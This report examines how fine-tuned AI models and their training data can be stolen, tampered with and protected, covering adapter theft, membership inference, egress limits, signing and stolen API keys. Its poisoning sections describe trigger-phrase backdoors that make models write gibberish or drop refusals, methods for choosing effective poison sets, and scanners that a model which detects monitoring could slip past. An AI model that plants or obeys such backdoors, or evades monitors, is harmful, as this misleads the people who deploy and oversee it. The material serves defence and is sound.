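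If Brightmoor had tuned a public model such as Meta's Llama, a thief could download W for free and would then have everything Brightmoor paid for. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that an adapter's published description usually names its base model. If the developer has never released the base model, the thief has to steal that too.

A service can also add AB to W in advance and store the result as one full-size file that works by itself. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) reports that a thief with several such models built on the same base can calculate the base's original weights.

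An unfinished checkpoint may work nearly as well as the final model. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot-control model completed 60% of its tasks after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and about 70% at later checkpoints.

The optimizer state is less useful to a thief than the saved weights, because the thief could continue the training from the weights alone and lose little. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight it trains. At four bytes each, the averages for an adapter with 42 million weights take up 336 MB, four times the size of the adapter. Because the averages come from the customer's examples, they might reveal something about the most recent ones, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

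### Text that a model has memorised

A model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models on German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, a task that did not require patients' names. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name in a real record and checked whether it continued with the right name.

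When it chose the most likely word at each step, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters got only six names right, the same number as before fine-tuning. The researchers also counted how many different names from the records appeared anywhere in the model's output. That count rose from 558 before fine-tuning to 1,236 after. Some of these are probably common names that the model would have produced without seeing the records.

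The test also assumes that the thief already has the text around the name, perhaps from an anonymised copy. It would be worse if the model gave out personal details when asked for something general, such as a list of phone numbers. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) treats that as a separate form of memorisation. Brightmoor may face a higher risk than the hospital did, because its model learns to write the replies in its chats, some of which repeat an address.

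### Testing whether a record was in the training data

A thief who has a list of people can use a stolen model to test whether each person's record was in the training data. This is called membership inference. If a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, a positive result reveals that person's diagnosis.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test for whether a text was in a fine-tuned model's training data. The test compares the model with its base at the points in the text where the fine-tuned model's best guess for the next token is wrong. Training on a text tends to raise the probability of the correct token even at these points. The score is the total increase in that probability across the points where it rose, divided by the total decrease across the points where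 it fell. A high score suggests that the text was in the training data.

The test covered 10,000 news passages from the training data and 10,000 others, allowing 1% false positives. It found 99.0% of the training passages when all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 had been trained, but 17.6% when only an adapter had been trained.

Even the higher figure can mislead when few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose a thief has 100,000 names, of which 1,000 were in the hospital's data. With 1% false positives, the test on the fully trained model flags 990 patients and 990 other people. A stricter threshold, with 0.1% false positives, found 98.1% of the passages after full training and 4.3% with an adapter. At that threshold, the thief would flag 99 other people in either case, along with 981 patients after full training but only 43 with an adapter. The adapter protects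 patients much better, but not all of them.

A public base model also helps the thief here. Ran and colleagues tried 15 membership tests on adapters trained with three passes through the data. They measured the chance that a test scores a random training record above a random outside one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On medical exam questions, comparing the adapter with the base model raised the best result from 0.689 to 0.775. As a defence, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, lowered the best result by up to 0.154 with little effect on quality.

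Leakage starts early in training. Ilić and colleagues found 54.1% of the training passages in another fully trained model after one pass through the data, and 90.2% after three. Early checkpoints can also make it easier to test whether a passage was used to train the final model. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) recommends using them mainly for a company's own audits because outsiders rarely have them, but someone who has robbed a training service might have all of them.

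These tests are less reliable when many records resemble each other. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports results on news articles that existed in several slightly different versions. When the training data contained only another version of an article, a test calibrated to a 1% false positive rate wrongly identified the missing version as training data 99.7% of the time. Brightmoor's customers often ask about late parcels in nearly the same words, so a thief could learn that the model was trained on such a complaint without learning who made it.

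Weights can also reveal business secrets. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to choose public web passages that would change the base model in a similar way. A new model trained on 1,000 of these passages sorted news articles with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the original fine-tuning data. A competitor could use a similar method to imitate what the model learned from Brightmoor's chats, although the method doesn't recover the chats themselves.

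### RAND's security levels and what followed

Most published advice on protecting weights comes from work on the largest AI developers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the US research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels. A company at level 1 can withstand amateurs, one at level 3 can withstand criminal groups and insiders, and one at level 5 might withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

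According to the text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's levels to set its security goals but does not adopt RAND's detailed measures. The framework recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, but says the whole field would have to do the same.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls against criminals and other non-state attackers. Two people must approve access to weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. It called these limits preliminary.

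The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, published in July 2025, calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life, according to ASIS International.

The newest proposals go much further. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want AI developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The weights would sit in an enclave with a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth, and staff would have to carry any larger transfer out on encrypted media. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the idea of security levels to research know-how. Some of that know-how fits into a short conversation, so a bandwidth cap can't protect it. Customers' adapters have a similar problem because they are much smaller than a full set of weights.

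### How far egress limits help

An egress limit works because a large file takes a long time to transfer. The transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the connection speed. The table assumes 2 bytes per weight and a limit of 100 megabits per second.

| File | Size | Time to leave | Time if first shrunk 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter with 42 million weights | 84 MB | 7 seconds | Under a second |
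| Model with 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Model with a trillion weights | 2 TB | 44 hours | 3 hours |

The last column uses a result from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). They compressed a small model to about one-sixteenth of its size, then retrained it briefly to repair the damage. The compressed model scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. They did not test adapters, but an adapter is small enough to steal without compression.

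A security team has time to notice a 44-hour theft and cut the connection, but not a seven-second one. To make stealing the adapter take 44 hours too, the service would have to limit its outgoing traffic to about 4,200 bits per second, or roughly 90 words of text a second across all customers.

A cap on the total amount of data leaving a data centre has the same weakness. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. But 10 GB is enough for 119 of these adapters, or for 50 copies of Brightmoor's 200 MB of chats.

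Much tighter limits on outgoing data would still not protect the adapter. Brown and colleagues model a thief who can only hide data in a chatbot's text answers, and by their highest estimates the thief could extract about 600 MB a day. At that rate, stealing a model with 1.8 trillion weights would take 6,000 days, or 188 days if the thief could shrink it by a factor of 32. Stealing the adapter would take less than three and a half hours.

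Egress limits designed for large developers' weights therefore do little to protect a single customer's adapter. They are more useful against bulk theft. Copying one adapter from each of 10,000 customers would take almost 19 hours at 100 megabits per second, so an alert might stop the theft before most of them were taken. The limits also give some protection to a customer who has trained all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model.

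Brightmoor could make its file slower to steal by training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of an adapter. The resulting 14 GB file would take 19 minutes to transfer out. The delay would not be worth it, because a stolen copy would probably reveal far more about who was in the training data than a stolen adapter would.

### Protections that do not depend on size

**Encrypted storage.** Encrypting model weights, like encrypting customers' chats, makes a stolen disk or backup useless but does not stop an intruder who controls the program that runs the model. The level 5 draft would allow decryption only inside the AI chip, but Thiergart and colleagues note that current commercial chips do not fully meet their requirements.

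**Narrow read access** is probably the most useful control for adapters. If a service divides 10,000 adapters among 100 serving programs and each program's credential gives access only to its own share, an intruder who takes over one program gets 100 adapters. Narrow access helps less when one customer keeps thousands of adapters on a single base model, as Cresta does at Fireworks, because the program that serves them may need to read them all. Engineers don't need standing access to any adapters. Deleting old checkpoints also helps.

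**Approval for export.** Anthropic's rule that two people must approve access suits a company with a few very valuable models. Staff at a training service could not check thousands of routine downloads with the same care, but each customer could check its own. Brightmoor might export a model twice a year, so asking a second employee to confirm the destination would take very little effort. This would stop an attacker who had changed the repository name in a job's settings, but the service would still have to restrict read access to stop one who could read the storage directly.

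A company could allow data to go only to approved sites, for example with its LiteLLM gateway. This stops the theft of an 84 MB file as easily as a 2 TB one, unless the thief can upload the file to one of those sites. Many companies would approve Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account.

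## Tampering with training data and model files

An intruder who can write to the storage that holds Brightmoor's adapter could change the model, and Brightmoor might use the altered version for months. There are three main ways to tamper with a model: poison its training examples, alter its weights after training, or hide code in a model file so that it runs when somebody loads the file.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the victim could observe |
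|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | Write access to the dataset, or a way to get text into it, such as a job writing examples | Odd examples, if somebody happens to read them; a model that behaves normally until the trigger appears |
| Altered weights | Write access to the stored file, or a way to swap it during a transfer | A changed hash, if somebody recorded the original one; otherwise only the model's behaviour |
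| Code in a model file | A way to get the victim to load the file, such as publishing it on Hugging Face | Unexpected programs, file access or network connections |

Poisoning and altered weights change a model's answers. Hidden code attacks the computer that loads the file, and the model may otherwise work perfectly.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

An attacker might need to poison far less training data than earlier experiments suggested. Those experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study of how much poisoned data an attack needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and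 colleagues, 2025) reports that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase.

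The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the output and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for any of them. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training data, or 0.00016%.

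The researchers chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or ignore its safety training, and that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters. The experiment also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

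A backdoor can survive that later training, at least when more of the training data is poisoned. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters still responded to the trigger with the attacker's chosen output after clean fine-tuning. Without the trigger, they produced that output in at most 0.06% of responses. But the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, about 600 times its share of the data for the largest model in the 2025 experiment. It is still unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for a backdoor to last.

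### Poison in fine-tuning data

Most customers of a training service start from someone else's model, so the results for fine-tuning matter more to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples in total. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A customer therefore can't rely on a large clean dataset to dilute the poisoned examples.

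An attacker can compromise fine-tuning by poisoning a small number of examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used 24,500 fine-tuning examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for the attack to succeed on more than 90% of prompts containing the trigger.

An attacker can also succeed much more often by choosing carefully which examples to poison. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) changed only that choice, keeping the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same, and the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Ranking examples one by one does not find the best set, because two examples that are effective separately may teach the model the same thing, while two weaker ones may complement each other. Trying every set is impossible, since there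 are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 examples from 900. The researchers instead trained a small model on a few hundred trial runs to predict which sets would work, then tested only the most promising ones.

A company that tests its defences with randomly chosen poisoned data could seriously underestimate the danger. An attacker needs a few hundred fine-tuning runs to search for more effective poisoned data, but predictions from small runs carried over to full-sized ones, which reduces the compute needed.

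None of the intruders at Fireworks, Qubole or Railway is known to have poisoned training data or models. This is only mildly reassuring, because the owner of a successfully poisoned model has little reason to check it for tampering.

### Finding the poison

Suppose an intruder poisons 90 of Brightmoor's 40,000 chats, and an employee reads 1,000 chats at random. The chance that the employee sees at least one poisoned chat is

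1 − (1 − 90/40,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 89%

If Brightmoor had 4 million chats, the chance would be only about 2%. The attacker needs roughly the same number of examples either way, so a large dataset is much harder to check by reading.

The employee also has to recognise poisoned examples. Gibberish is obvious, but a chat in which Brightmoor promises a refund after an unusual phrase might look like good customer service. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that reviewers struggle to spot poisoned examples written by a language model. Automatic filters that score each example's quality can remove most of them, but the attack may still work if a few dozen get through.

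Comparing hashes would reveal edits made after the upload, but not poison already in the data when it was uploaded, such as examples written by a malicious contractor. An outsider could also open support chats and type the trigger, but Brightmoor's staff write the replies that the model learns to imitate, so the outsider would control only half of each example.

Anthropic considers data poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned data before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty has been getting access to training data, not producing enough poisoned data. That is true of an outsider, but an intruder in a training service's storage already has that access.

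Looking for the backdoor after training is much less promising. If the trigger is any three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹² possible phrases, and testing them all at 100 a second would take more than 300 years. A close guess wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because Souly and colleagues' models behaved normally when given a phrase similar to the trigger. Brightmoor would do better to limit who can write to the dataset and record its hash early.

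### Altered weights

An intruder can skip the training data and replace the finished model, as Unit 42 did in its test on Vertex AI. Insiders can do it too. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on checking model files, cites the case of an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

Tampering with a popular base model could affect everyone who fine-tunes it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists attacks in which a backdoor in the base model survives the customer's fine-tuning, and others in which the backdoor appears only after fine-tuning. Brightmoor could test the base model thoroughly and still miss the second kind.

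Altered weights can also threaten confidentiality. The same survey describes an attack that makes it easier to work out whose records the victim used to fine-tune the model. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model could expose its patients even if nobody had broken into its own files.

### Model files that run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can make Python import and call a function. Normally, the function creates something harmless, such as a table of numbers. If an attacker names a function that runs system commands, the attacker's command runs as soon as somebody loads the file, with that person's permissions. Pickle allows this by design, and Python's documentation warns users not to load files they do not trust.

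PyTorch, a widely used software library for training models, still uses pickle. Its weights-only setting reduces the danger by accepting only tables of numbers and simple values and blocking all other imports.

Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, stores a model without any commands for the loading program to run. Each file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers, which the program copies into memory. But the numbers may still come from a poisoned or altered model.

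The weights also need separate code that defines the structure of the model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that weights-only formats shift the need for trust from the weights file to this code. A safe weights file gives little protection to someone who also downloads unsafe code from the same stranger. A training service can avoid this problem by using its own checked copy of the code for each type of model it supports.

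#### Formats that only look safe

Some formats try to store a whole model, including its structure, without pickle. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in two of them, one from the model-building library Keras and the other from Skops, a library for sharing models. Each flaw let a model file run an attacker's code, even though both formats describe the model in JSON, a plain-text format that cannot run anything by itself.

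The problem was in how the libraries turned the text back into a model. In one case, the description named an ordinary Python function as a layer, and Keras ran it. In response, the Keras team restricted it to functions from a few trusted sources, mainly Keras's own code. The researchers then found functions in that code that could switch off Keras's "safe mode". For models in an older format, safe mode had never worked, and Keras gave no warning. The developers have since fixed all six flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

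The name of Keras's "safe mode" setting seems to have misled people. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would be loading somebody else's model in Keras. The average rating rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number who worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small, but that is a large change for a setting the researchers had bypassed in three ways.

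### Scanning models and watching them load

Hugging Face scans uploaded models and labels those that pass as safe. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited the six flaws they had found, several weeks after those flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three of the files unsafe and two safe. The sixth got no label because one of the scans never finished. The two files labelled safe were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Hugging Face also labelled some harmless Keras models unsafe.

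Scanners of this kind mostly search for known tricks. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team instead loaded each model and used a program called RE-MOAT to record every request the model made to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a network. Models built with the same library make very similar requests, so RE-MOAT needs a list of only 4 to 21 expected actions for each library and stage of use, and it flags anything else.

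The researchers compared it with five other tools on 334 models. Some of these tools refuse to load a suspicious file instead of flagging it, and the table counts both responses the same way.

| Tool | Method | Harmless models flagged or refused | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches for known dangerous patterns | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| ModelTracer | Watches for a few dangerous actions | 0.4% | 28.8% |
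| PyTorch weights-only | Accepts only numbers and simple values | 42.5% | 0% |
| Fickling | Accepts only imports from trusted libraries | 42.5% | 0% |
| PickleBall | Works out what a model may do from the code of the library that made it | 26.5% | 0% |
| RE-MOAT | Watches for any unexpected action | 0% | 0% |

RE-MOAT's perfect score depends on what counts as malicious. The researchers reclassified 21 of the 80 malicious models as harmless, mostly because they did nothing worse than print a message. With the original labels, RE-MOAT missed 26.2% of the malicious models. The change seems reasonable if the goal is to protect a computer, but a file that prints a message could be an attacker's trial run.

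A low false alarm rate matters because malicious models are rare. Among 77,974 files from Hugging Face, RE-MOAT flagged 23, and all 23 were malicious. A tool with ModelScan's false alarm rate would also have flagged about 9,900 harmless files. However, the researchers inspected only the files that RE-MOAT flagged, so nobody knows how many malicious files it missed. RE-MOAT also has no defence against a model that detects monitoring and suppresses its malicious behaviour.

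A training service could load each uploaded model this way in the same kind of disposable sandbox it uses for datasets. The test would not find a backdoor in the weights, because a poisoned model makes the same requests to the computer as a clean one.

### Signing a model

Signing lets a customer check that nobody has changed a model since the signer approved it. Brightmoor's finished model might consist of an adapter, a configuration file and a tokenizer. The process has four steps:

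1. The service computes a hash of each file, hᵢ = H(fileᵢ).
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, M.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key: s = Sign(private key, M).
4. Before loading the model, Brightmoor's server checks s against M with the matching public key and computes each hash again. It refuses the model if a hash differs, a file is missing, or there is a file that is not on the list.

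If an intruder changes a single number in the adapter, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the intruder also replaces the hash in the manifest, the manifest's signature is no longer valid, and making a new one requires the private key.

OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, is a standard format for signing a folder of model files. Nvidia already signs the models in its catalogue this way. But a signature only protects companies that check it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies still have to set up the check themselves on the machines that download and run the models.

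The same method works for data. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposed signed manifests for datasets, software and models, with a check before each training run and again before anyone uses the model.

#### What checking costs

The server has to read every byte of the model to compute the hashes. Gan and Ghodsi report that this takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT-2 XL, an older 8.6 GB model. At that speed, the 84 MB adapter from the earlier example would take a quarter of a second, and a 140 GB model would take about seven minutes. A company that loads the large model many times a day might check it only once, and an intruder could then change the stored copy without anyone noticing.

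Gan and Ghodsi's program, Sentry, hashes a model on the GPU once the model is in the GPU's memory. It divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many of them at once, and combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The fastest version was between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on a CPU, depending on the model and the type of hash. For GPT-2 XL, it needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory. Signing the result took about 9 milliseconds.

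Checking on the GPU also catches changes made between the disk and the GPU, which an earlier check would miss. Sentry can also check training data as it arrives. With small batches, this took up 13% of the time needed to load and prepare a set of images and 5% for a set of texts. The overhead is therefore a poor reason not to check a model every time it loads, at least on the Nvidia GPUs that Sentry supports.

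### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files match a list signed by someone with access to the signing key. It does not show who signed the list, how the files were made or whether the model is safe to use.

The signature doesn't protect against tampering that happens before the service signs the model. If an intruder poisons Brightmoor's chats before training starts, the service will train a backdoored model, compute the hashes and sign the manifest in good faith. Brightmoor's server will find nothing wrong, because it only checks that the model hasn't changed since the service made it.

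Anyone who steals the signing key can also produce a valid signature for any model. No theft of a model-signing key seems to have been publicly reported, but attackers have used the LiteLLM project's real credential to publish altered versions of its software.

Sigstore, a signing system that OpenSSF Model Signing can use, avoids long-lived keys. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) explains that the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that works for one signature. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit. A thief who breaks in later won't find a key to steal, but one who takes over the signer's account can still get a certificate. The log would show the thief's signature, but this helps only if the account's owner monitors the log. Brightmoor's server must also check that the signature came from the service's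 account, because anyone with an account can get a valid signature from Sigstore.

#### Intact weights in a malicious wrapper

The signature may also cover too few files. A model usually runs inside a wrapper, a script that reads settings from a configuration file, prepares each question and formats the answer. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left the weights unchanged and modified only the wrapper and its settings. When two hidden conditions were true, the wrapper altered the model's answers, for example by adding a banner.

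In the five models the researchers tested against defences, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. When they signed the model but not the wrapper and settings, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. The drop probably came from how the experiment displayed and scored the answers, because a signature on the weights can't stop a script it doesn't cover. Signing all the files blocked the attack.

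The attack is less realistic than it appears from these numbers. One of the hidden conditions required a secret key on the victim's machine, so the attacker would need some control over that machine's settings, and could probably do more damage with that control. A simpler wrapper would not need the key but would be easier to spot. The signed manifest should still include every file that can affect the answers, because software around an untouched model can harm users, as the tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace did. Even then, a malicious developer can sign their own complete package, so the customer has to decide whose signature to trust.

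Finding a fault in a model also doesn't invalidate its signature. If Brightmoor replaces a model that promised too many refunds, an intruder could put the old version back and it would still pass the signature check. To prevent this, Brightmoor's server needs to check the version as well as the signature.

### Provenance records

A provenance record is a signed statement of which data, code and machine produced a file. It can cover some of what a simple signature does not. If the record for Brightmoor's adapter includes the hash of the training data, Brightmoor can compare it with the hash of the file it uploaded and discover that somebody edited the chats in between. An intruder who controls the training service could still make it sign a false record, but hardware attestation makes this harder.

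In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI data security. They recommended tracking where data comes from, using hashes to detect changes in storage and in transit, and signing each approved revision. These measures would protect Brightmoor's chats from an intruder who edits them in storage, but not from a contractor who submits poisoned examples that Brightmoor then approves.

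Existing standards for provenance records come from ordinary software and fit AI poorly. SLSA, one of the best known, covers the source code and the machine that built a program, but *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover how the program then reached the user. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that neither SLSA nor in-toto, a related standard, can represent the history of a typical model, which may involve work from several organisations and training runs that nobody can repeat exactly.

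An outsider can check the record of some steps after training by repeating them exactly. One such step is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller computer. A third party often does this, so the developer's signature on the original weights does not cover the file that people actually run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face. None included enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes, partly because the file format has no place for some of the necessary settings.

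Missing settings seem to be the main obstacle to reproducing the converted files. For four of the collections, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. If publishers released these settings with each model, anyone could check whether the conversion had added a backdoor, but the check would not detect a backdoor already in the original weights.

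## Detecting a theft, revoking keys and telling customers

A hash check can reveal that a model was tampered with, but no similar check works for a stolen key, because copying a key doesn't change it. The key's owner usually learns of the theft when somebody uses the key or when the service that lost it sends a warning. The warning is less useful if the thief has already started using the key.

### How fast thieves use a key

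The most detailed record covers two companies whose keys to Amazon's Bedrock service leaked in one of the October 2026 break-ins. Read and McCarthy found that somebody using a home internet connection tried both keys within 30 minutes of the theft. That person could not get an answer from Claude Fable 5.1 but got one from Opus 5.5.

For the next few days, the only activity on the keys was the small daily checks described earlier. The checks on the two keys came about a minute apart, so one program was probably working through a list. On the fourth day, somebody tried the first key on one model after another and looked up the account's usage limits. Bulk use began 22 seconds later and reached about 800,000 calls over 30 hours, until the key stopped working for the thief. The second key had more restrictions. It resurfaced after seven days with what looked like a resale group, and one address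 made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, according to Infobae. More than a million of those calls succeeded. Together, the two thefts cost over $100,000 at list prices.

About 1.7 million calls succeeded across both keys, at an average of roughly 6 cents each. At that price, even 120 test calls in a day would have cost only about $7. The table shows how much each owner could have saved by revoking the key sooner. It also includes a key that gives access to Brightmoor's 40,000 chats.

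| Key revoked after | First key | Second key | Key to Brightmoor's chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | A test call | A test call | The thief may have every chat |
| A day | Up to about 120 test calls | Up to about 120 test calls | No further loss unless Brightmoor adds chats |
| A week | All 800,000 calls | Test calls, or the start of the bulk use | The thief may also have a week of new chats |

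For these two companies, a warning within a day would have been nearly as useful as one within an hour. A warning after a week would have come too late for the first and barely in time for the second.

The time between a key's theft and its misuse varies widely, and a few cases can't establish a usual delay. OpenCode warned affected users a day after the attack of 16 October, but some already had charges of hundreds of dollars or more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). In a 2024 experiment, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key on GitHub. Strangers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only after about 40 days, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*.

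If a stolen key gives access to data, taking even an hour to revoke it is usually too long. If the stolen data includes passwords, warning customers quickly can still protect the accounts and systems those passwords unlock.

### What reveals a theft

**Access logs.** Brightmoor can log the use of its own bucket and AI keys without the training service's help. By default, AWS records when somebody takes on a role but not which files they read. After the Qubole thefts, investigators advised customers to search their logs from 1 October for Qubole's account, then trace what it did with secrets and files, according to AndreyEx's *Хакеры используют доверенный доступ к AWS для взлома нескольких облачных сред*. Customers who had not switched on file-level logging could see that the account had got in, but not everything that was taken.

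AI services can leave a similar gap. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that none of the victims whose accounts Permiso investigated in 2024 had turned on logging of prompts and answers, so they couldn't tell what the thieves were using the models for. Logs can also fail without anybody noticing. OpenAI (2026) reports that a change to its systems in November 2025 made it drop some customers' audit records, which it discovered the following February when a customer complained.

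The two Bedrock keys had previously been used mostly from the supplier's machines, so an alert for use from any other network could have caught the first test, days before the bulk use. An alert for high usage would have missed that test. Help Net Security describes a group of thieves that kept its test requests too small to set off alarms.

To set such an alert, Brightmoor needs to know the service's addresses, which it may be able to work out from its own logs. It could also refuse requests from any other address. In a case that Cloudflare investigated, a stolen token worked from any network and had no rate limit. The attackers made about 400 requests in an hour for copies of databases, according to Columbus Post, though Cloudflare did not confirm that they got any.

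**Spending limits.** The Hacker News (2026) relays a user's report that a stolen Google key ran up $82,314 in two days on an account that normally cost $180 a month. A cap at ten times the usual monthly spending would have stopped the thief at $1,800, about 2% of the bill, while a budget alert would only have sent a message.

A cap takes effect only after the provider has counted the usage. The thief who supplied Jet Night spent roughly $2,000 a minute, so a ten-minute delay would allow about $20,000 more in charges. Once the thief has used up the allowance, the cap also stops Brightmoor's own website from using the model. Giving each project its own key and cap limits that damage. Someone with a general cloud key might raise the cap or switch on another service, so Mandiant advises companies to watch for changes to their AI accounts as well as for high bills.

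A decoy credential, or canary token, is a key that no legitimate program uses and that alerts its owner when somebody tries it. The pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, planted decoy AWS keys in settings files on bait servers. When a thief tries one, the alert and the server's records together show the IP address of the visitor who took it and what else that visitor did.

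HD Moore's test of AI hosting companies used the same kind of decoy. Thieves tried some of the AWS keys within hours, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The three affected hosts did not know of the thefts until Moore's company, Dragos, told them, at least according to *AI Data Privacy Gap* on the business site Under30CEO.

OpenRouter, which had passed requests to these hosts, is adopting the same test and has removed three providers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says nobody has identified them.

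Brightmoor can run all four of these checks itself, but the first three cover only its own accounts. For a dataset stored at the service, a decoy is the only alarm Brightmoor controls, and it goes off only if the thief tries the decoy. Brightmoor should use a different decoy for each supplier, so that an alert shows which supplier lost it. Each decoy should be in a file separate from the training chats, because the model might otherwise memorise it and repeat it to a customer.

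### Revoking a key without breaking everything

Deleting a file does not cancel the keys in it. An AI provider checks each key it receives against its own list of valid keys, and that list doesn't change when Brightmoor deletes a chat or an entry on the training service's dashboard. Infobae reports that Fireworks warned its customers about this and told them to revoke each key with the company that issued it, create a new one and check the records for unauthorised use.

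The owner also has to find the copies of the key that its own programs use, because revoking it stops those programs as well as the thief. This can be difficult. The WalkScore key that Leon found in Common Crawl appeared on 1,871 subdomains, according to SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data*.

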